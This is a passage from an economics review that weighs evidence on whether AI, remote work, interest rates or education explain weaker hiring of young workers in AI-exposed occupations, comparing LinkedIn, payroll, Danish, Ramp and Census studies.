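More than half of the engineers the company hired while its offices were open were under 29, compared with fewer than a third of those it hired while they were closed. Other things also changed in 2020, including who was looking for work, but the company returned to younger recruits after reopening. Throughout the period, it also hired older people for posts far from their teams. Both patterns fit the remote-work explanation well.

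The three economists see a similar pattern nationally. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel 2026), a post for the New York Fed, reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The increase was concentrated in occupations that people can do remotely. By their rough calculation, remote work explains 64% of the rise up to 2024. The difference between younger and older graduates remains when they hold AI exposure constant.

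The 64% is best read as an upper estimate, because the calculation includes the effects of anything else that raised young people's unemployment in those occupations. Even so, remote work would explain more directly than interest rates why young workers were harmed and their older colleagues were not.

### Two studies that disagree about remote work

The jobs that people can do from home are often the jobs that AI can help with, so researchers may confuse the effects of remote work with those of AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that this has happened in many studies of AI. They ranked 683 occupations by exposure to remote work and by exposure to AI, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

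In their model, an employer values a junior both for this year's work and for the experienced worker the junior will become:

V = (a + λS) ÷ (r + λ + d)

V is a junior's value to the firm, and *a* is the junior's yearly output minus pay and the cost of supervision. S is the value of an experienced worker, λ is the rate at which juniors become experienced, *r* is the discount rate, and *d* is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose S is 100,000, *r* is 5% and *d* is 15%. If both kinds of worker are equally hard to recruit, the firm in the model hires them in proportion to their value.

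| Invented example | Yearly gain from a junior (*a*) | Average time to become experienced | Value of a junior | Juniors as a share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the office | 5,000 | 3 years | 72,000 | 42% |
| Working remotely | 0 | 4 years | 56,000 | 36% |

Slower learning and more costly supervision reduce the share of juniors even though AI plays no part in the example.

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea with 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day a week. They then estimated how the junior share of new hires had changed by 2023–2025 in occupations with more of each kind of exposure.

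Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with their payroll data and got the opposite result. The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of hires when exposure is one standard deviation higher. The Stanford figures compare 2025 alone with 2019.

| Study and comparison | Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, by state and occupation | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
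| | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Lambert and Schindler, by firm and broad occupation | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Stanford payroll data, by state and occupation | AI | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| | Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

Once the analysis includes remote work, the apparent effect of AI mostly disappears in the LinkedIn data but grows in the payroll data, where the effect of remote work disappears.

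Both sides have tested their results in other ways. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work remained the stronger predictor with most alternative measures of exposure to remote work or AI, and when they left out any one group of occupations. They also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with other firms that had a similar mix of occupations. In later years, the junior share of hires fell by about one percentage point more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs.

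The Stanford researchers looked separately at occupations that are hard to do from home. Some of these, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, are still exposed to AI. Young people's employment in these exposed jobs also grew more slowly than in less-exposed jobs done in person. This is the best evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation, because it can hardly have made it harder to train bank tellers who still work at the branch.

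Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the different datasets. That may be correct, but the studies also define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler use seniority labels that Revelio, the data company, derives from job titles and work histories, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. If firms give young recruits more senior titles, the share of juniors falls in the LinkedIn data, but the share of young workers does not fall in the payroll data. A 40-year-old who starts again in a junior post raises the share of juniors in the LinkedIn data but not the share of young workers in the payroll data.

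The Stanford replication also has a weakness. If AI explains the decline, exposure to AI should make no difference between 2018 and 2019, long before ChatGPT. But when the researchers include both exposures, the estimate for 2018 is −0.59 points, which is too large to dismiss as chance. The young share of hires was therefore already shifting between exposed and less-exposed occupations before the pandemic, which makes the later estimates less convincing as a measure of AI's effect.

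Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines can read. A manager who has learned to send a junior written instructions and receive a finished file can send the same instructions to a language model. The Stanford study also cites research in which firms that had adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If this is right, holding remote work constant may remove part of AI's effect from the estimate, and some of the decline at firms that advertised remote jobs may be due to AI.

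Remote work probably contributes to beginners' difficulties, since the evidence from the online retailer directly supports this. But it does not explain most of the gap in the payroll data. Lambert and Schindler say that their results do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, and they had no measure of which firms had adopted AI to compare with their measure of remote work.

### Education

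Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree reduces the gap among early-career workers from 17.9 points to 9.1. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjust for interest rates and remote work, the gap falls to 8.0 points and is no longer statistically significant. In the larger set of firms present since 2021, adjusting for degrees alone reduces the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is also not significant.

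The estimate of 8.0 points is compatible with anything from a small advantage for exposed occupations to a deficit of about 19 points, so these results do not show that the gap is zero. The range is wide because few occupations can be compared with others that have a similar share of graduates but different exposure. In the least exposed quintile, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, whereas many highly exposed occupations consist mostly of graduates.

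Education could be a confounder if something unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic, has harmed young graduates. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 16 to 19 in mid-2020, so many of them missed normal teaching at school or university, while their older colleagues had already finished their education. This could explain why employers became less keen on young recruits in jobs that depend on formal education. It is a weaker explanation for the similar gap in occupations that employ few graduates.

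Education could also be part of how AI affects employment, as in the test of codified knowledge. If AI mainly replaces book-learning, the share of graduates also partly measures exposure to AI, so holding it constant removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The payroll data cannot be used to choose between these interpretations, because both predict weaker hiring of young people in jobs that require a degree. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, young people's employment has fallen overall, with only small differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI. This could reflect a problem with graduate jobs in general, but AI could also have affected nearly all of these occupations to some extent, since none is in the least exposed quintile.

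Frank and colleagues favour the view that the market for new graduates has weakened in general. They also looked at whether AI has made a degree less useful, using 3 million university syllabuses to estimate how far each graduate's courses covered tasks that language models can do. Among people who started their first job after ChatGPT's launch, those whose courses covered more of these tasks found work slightly faster and earned slightly more in exposed occupations. One would expect the opposite if AI had made this knowledge redundant. However, the effects are small and the syllabuses end in 2017. Students also choose their own courses, so part of the difference may be due to more able or ambitious students choosing these courses.

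Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment for degrees as the ends of a range. The range fairly expresses the uncertainty about education, but the true effect of AI could lie outside it if other confounders matter. The difference between 9 and 18 points is also large enough to change how seriously one should take the finding.

### Comparisons within the same firm

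Some confounders affect whole companies. A retailer with heavy debts may stop hiring when interest rates rise, and young people in exposed jobs may happen to work at such companies more often than other young people do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues deal with this through the within-firm comparison that produced their earlier headline numbers. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected employment) = firm's level in each quintile + firm's change in each month + quintile's change in each month

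The last term is the one of interest. Suppose a firm employs 100 young people in its most exposed jobs and 100 in its least exposed. If a hiring freeze reduces both groups to 90, the firm-wide term accounts for the whole decline. If the exposed group falls to 85 while the other falls to 90, the last term measures only the difference between 85 and 90, about 5.7 log points.

Results for the most exposed quintile depend on which firms the researchers include. The strictest version includes only firms with at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month, and whose monthly headcounts of these workers add up to at least 100 in each quintile. The table shows estimates for early-career workers, in log points. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference.

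| Data and choice of firms | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, strictest rules | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| June 2026 data, same rules | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| June 2026 data, fewest restrictions | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The estimate for the most exposed quintile is no longer statistically significant under the original rules, but it is still significant with the fewest restrictions, partly because that version includes more firms. It is worrying that corrections to job codes and new data could change one of the study's main results so much. The estimate for the fourth quintile is more reassuring because it is similar in every version.

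The estimates for the two quintiles are too imprecise to tell whether they really differ, and exposure scores are too rough to put much weight on the exact ranking. This makes it hard to test whether the most exposed occupations had the larger fall within firms, as one might expect if AI caused the decline.

All the recent within-firm estimates for the most exposed quintile are much smaller than the simple gap. This suggests that part of the gap arose because young people in exposed jobs were more likely to work at companies that were growing slowly or shrinking. Those companies may have had financial problems unrelated to AI. They may also have used AI to cut staff in many kinds of job at once, in which case the within-firm estimates would wrongly exclude some of AI's effect. These estimates also depend on firms that employ young people in both exposed and less-exposed jobs, so a small accounting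 practice with only office staff contributes little to them.

The within-firm decline started late, as the SIEPR brief also noted, which gives some support to an explanation that combines AI with other factors. In their February note, the Stanford researchers accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the fall before 2024. Their timing analysis is now less secure for the most exposed quintile because it used data from before the corrections.

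Comparing workers at the same firm also doesn't control for confounders that vary by occupation. If a bank finds accountants harder to train remotely than security guards, or thinks recent accounting graduates are less well prepared, it will hire fewer young accountants than young guards, and the difference will appear in the model as an effect of AI exposure.

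## Evidence from firms that adopt AI and from other data

Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many ways, and adjustments are unlikely to remove every confounder. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a more direct test. Suppose two banks hire similar young accountants from the same universities, but only one bank uses AI. If the pandemic left those graduates less prepared, or high interest rates made banks cautious, both banks should hire fewer of them. If AI is replacing young accountants, the bank that uses it should cut back more.

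Economists often make this comparison using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in employment at other firms from the change at adopting firms. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. The result can still mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. In the invented cases below, employment of young people would have fallen by 5% at an ordinary firm without AI.

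| Invented case | Adopting firms | Other firms | Estimated effect, in points | True effect on adopters, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces hiring only at adopters | −15% | −5% | −10 | −10 |
| The same, but adopters were growing faster anyway | −5% | −5% | 0 | −10 |
| Other firms cut back as much because they expect to use AI soon | −15% | −15% | 0 | −10 |
| AI has no effect, but adopters were short of money | −15% | −5% | −10 | 0 |

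The method can therefore hide a real effect or produce a false one. Researchers can check whether the two groups were following the same trend before adoption. This check can reveal long-standing differences in growth, but not another cause that begins at the same time as AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that it is also hard in such studies to measure adoption well and to account for firms' expectations.

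### Firms that recruit people to install AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) asked whether AI is "seniority-biased", meaning that it lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. The two Harvard researchers used Revelio's data, mostly from LinkedIn, on about 281,000 American firms and 66 million workers from 2015 to early 2025. As in Lambert and Schindler's study, "junior" refers to the job, not the worker's age.

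To find firms that adopt AI, the researchers searched almost 200 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. Any firm with at least one such advertisement counts as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters are 3.7% of the firms but account for 16% of employment. They have 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and just over half of the adopters are in information or professional services.

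Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and again found a relative fall in junior employment of about 9%. Junior employment at adopters also shrank by about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while senior employment in the highly exposed occupations kept growing faster.

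The decline came from hiring, as in the payroll data. Adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison predicted, and about 1.1 fewer juniors left their jobs. The researchers describe this as an 80% drop in hiring, but they seem to have divided by the average for all firms, which is about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and hire roughly 15, so the drop is closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits the fall in employment better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors per quarter comes to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

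These numbers are also better evidence than the payroll data that firms did not simply cut hiring equally at every level. Adopters hire about seven juniors a quarter for every 100 they employ, and about five seniors for every 100. An equal cut would therefore have slowed senior employment by about 70% as much as junior employment, but no such slowdown appears.

### What happened to junior tasks at those firms

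Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested the routine-task explanation by matching a sample of advertisements to the tasks in O*NET. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' junior advertisements, relative to other firms', but not in their senior ones. The result for juniors is only marginally significant. They found no sign that juniors were taking over work that seniors used to do, which gives little support to the hope that firms will give beginners harder tasks.

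They then looked at how people use Claude in different occupations. Automation made up more than half of the classified use in occupations with mostly junior positions, compared with 40% in occupations with mostly senior ones. This is some of the evidence that the Stanford regression could not provide, although it still compares occupations rather than the juniors and seniors within them.

However, junior work does not necessarily include more tasks that AI can do. Wang and colleagues found that senior job advertisements listed more of these tasks on average than junior ones. If both results are right, the important distinction is whether AI takes over a task or helps with it, which a simple exposure score does not measure.

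### The problem of timing

In the main comparison, a firm counts as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for someone to install AI in 2025. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when most of them had not yet posted such an advertisement. About 30 firms a month posted their first one before 2023, and the number peaked at 456 in August 2023. So at most of these firms, AI was probably not yet doing juniors' work when the decline began.

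The researchers suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, since slowing recruitment costs less than dismissing people later. That is plausible, but any other pressure on large, technology-minded firms in early 2023 would produce the same pattern. The researchers tested one such pressure, interest rates, and found that AI adopters had not cut junior employment more than other firms after unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021. The 2022 increases may have had different effects from those earlier changes, a limitation that also applies to the Stanford test.

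A second comparison by Hosseini and Lichtinger deals with timing better because it lines firms up by the date of their first advertisement. Adopters did not differ significantly from other firms in the two years before that date. Junior employment at adopters began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years, while senior employment showed no comparable decline. A shock that hit all these firms at once could not easily produce this pattern.

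The two comparisons are hard to reconcile. If the effect takes two years to reach 8%, the average across all adopters should have been much smaller by mid-2024, when many had only just adopted AI or had not yet done so, but the main comparison gives 9%. Expectations do not seem to explain the difference, because junior employment was not falling before the first advertisement. The 9% probably includes something besides the effect of AI already in use. The second comparison is therefore the better evidence that adoption affects junior employment, although a firm may install AI and hire fewer juniors as parts of the same reorganisation.

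### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reached a different conclusion in Denmark. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of jobs, hours and earnings through December 2024.

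Young Danes' employment has also declined in several of these occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. The early-career share of employment was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Denmark therefore has something like the American age pattern, despite its different schools, employers and labour laws.

But the share did not fall measurably more at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even the largest effect compatible with the data would account for this much of the national fall:

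0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the 0.6. The researchers also found no change in the mix of people who were hired or who left, and no effect on young workers where employers provided their own chatbots and training as well as encouragement.

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users at workplaces with active AI initiatives reported taking on entirely new ones, such as checking AI output. This is direct evidence against a key assumption of the routine-task explanation, that firms respond to saved hours by employing fewer people. The Danish study also rules out average effects on users' earnings of more than 2%, which fits the flat pay in the Stanford data.

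Chatbots may even have helped some people enter new fields. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, particularly to become IT support specialists or office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard connect this with the experiments in which AI helped less experienced workers most. People new to a job may also use chatbots more often.

The Danish result is strong evidence that encouraging chatbots did not reduce junior employment by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about AI that works without much human involvement, which has spread since. Workers in the comparison workplaces also used AI, since about 40% of those whose employers offered no encouragement, tools or training had used a chatbot at work. And if employers everywhere hired less because of what they expected AI to do, comparing the two groups would not reveal that effect. The researchers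 acknowledge this and mention such hiring freezes, along with the wider economy, as possible causes of the national decline.

### American firms that spend heavily on AI

Payment records show adoption more directly than job advertisements do. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used the accounts of 21,559 American firms that use Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They ranked adopters by their AI spending per employee in those months and called the top third high-intensity adopters. According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, this group spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month, compared with $2.78 among the rest.

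| Change over the two years after adoption | Total employment | Entry-level employment |
|---|---|---|
| High-intensity adopters | +10.2% | +12.0% |

Total employment at the lighter spenders did not change detectably. Among the heavy spenders, entry-level employment grew at least as fast as total employment, contrary to what seniority-biased technological change predicts. This result contrasts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's, even though both studies use Revelio's workforce data and count its two lowest seniority levels as junior.

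Differences between the firms that adopt AI and those that don't probably explain much of this. Ramp's adopters were larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought any AI, so Kharazian and colleagues compared them with firms that reached a similar level of spending later. This comparison is sensible, but it does not account for a start-up that raises money, then buys AI and hires staff in the same month. The growth was also concentrated in information firms. The study shows that heavy use of AI can accompany the hiring of beginners, but not that AI caused the hiring or that a bank or an insurance company would do the same.

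The three studies also measure AI adoption in different ways. A firm that recruits someone to install AI may be planning to automate work, a Danish employer that encourages chatbots is mostly helping its existing staff, and a firm that spends heavily on AI could be doing either. Whether firms use AI to automate work or to complement workers may therefore explain part of the disagreement. The Danish study has the best employment records of the three but covers the mildest form of adoption. The evidence that a firm's own use of AI reduces its junior hiring comes mainly from Hosseini and Lichtinger, and two careful studies with other measures of adoption do not confirm it.

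### States where people use more AI

Since the Stanford researchers could not identify firms, they compared states. They used Anthropic's February 2026 data to sort states into four tiers by their use of Claude relative to the size of their labour force. In the tier with the most use, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed quintile had fallen by about 19% since November 2022. The fall was smallest in the tier with the least use.

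This 19% is a fall in employment in one quintile, for which the national figure is 12%, and not the study's headline shortfall.

One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, and there is no obvious reason why interest rates or pandemic schooling would produce it. But states where people use Claude most may also have more technology companies and remote work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not adjust for either. The usage data also became available more than three years after the decline began. The comparison of states adds a little support for an effect of AI, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison of firms would be.

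### Young workers in government records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, makes it less likely that the age pattern is peculiar to ADP's clients. It uses official records that link employers with their employees, grouped by industry and state, so finance in Ohio, for example, would be one group and finance in Texas another.

Hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries most exposed to AI, and stayed lower. *You’re (not) Hired* estimates that employment of this age group in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the following ten quarters, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The payroll data also show a decline mainly from reduced hiring, but this estimate doesn't rely on one company's clients or on job titles. It is less precise about the work people do because it measures exposure by industry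 rather than occupation, so a bank's security guards count as exposed along with its accountants.

Tucker also estimated that interest rate shocks through 2023 may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025. However, Tucker found no evidence that these shocks explain why hiring fell so fast at the most exposed firms compared with others. The rest of the decline is not necessarily due to AI, since remote work and other confounders could have contributed.

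The speed of the fall counts against the AI explanation because, according to the SIEPR brief, AI models could do very little in 2022. Firms could have acted on expectations, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but few can have made definite plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Tucker's paper among the studies in which exposed and less-exposed work was already diverging before ChatGPT. The government records make the decline in young people's hiring more credible, but they do not establish what started it.

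### What the national survey shows

The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, allows a comparison by both age and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the survey and ADP's data to calculate the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles among early-career workers from 2022 to 2024. The table gives both gaps in percentage points.

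| Industries | ADP sample | National survey | Margin of error in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The overall gap in the survey is a sixth of the gap in the ADP sample and could be due to chance. Limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP more closely, hardly changes the result (−1.9 points).

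Part of the difference may come from the survey. The Census Bureau improved its estimates of migration in 2024, which changed the weights it uses to scale up from respondents to the whole population. It advises users to compare percentages and averages across years instead of totals where they can, but the Stanford study measures changes in total employment. When the researchers counted respondents without weighting them, the overall gap grew from 2.2 points to 4.7. In education, health and public administration, the exposed jobs' advantage shrank by 13 points, to about half its size. Removing the weights therefore changes the results, but the two sources still disagree.

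In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely. The survey's estimate there has a wide margin of error, but the range excludes zero. This is good evidence that the decline in ordinary office industries is real and not a quirk of the payroll sample.

Several of the AI explanations do not easily account for the result in education, health and public administration. A young bookkeeper at a hospital does much the same routine, rule-based work as one at a bank, and has no more tacit knowledge. If hiring depended only on what AI can do, employment of exposed young workers should have fallen relative to that of less-exposed young workers in both places. In the survey, it grew much faster in schools, hospitals and government than employment of less-exposed young people there. Employers in these sectors may have been slower to adopt AI, or growing demand and public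 funding may have outweighed its effect.

Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain this division between industries at least as well as AI does, because they would probably affect private companies that depend on investors more than schools or public hospitals. The division therefore does not support AI over the business cycle as the explanation, but it does suggest that employers' circumstances matter as much as the tasks in a job.

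Young people missing from ADP's sample may also be working elsewhere, a possibility that particularly concerns Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Their main sample leaves out new firms and has few small ones, while Americans have been applying to start businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate. If a graduate who would once have joined a large accounting firm joins a new company with eight employees, the payroll sample shows one job fewer and the national survey shows no change. Entry-level hiring could therefore fall more at established firms than across the economy. The 12% decline that Tucker found in records not limited to one payroll company's clients suggests that such moves explain only part of the gap.
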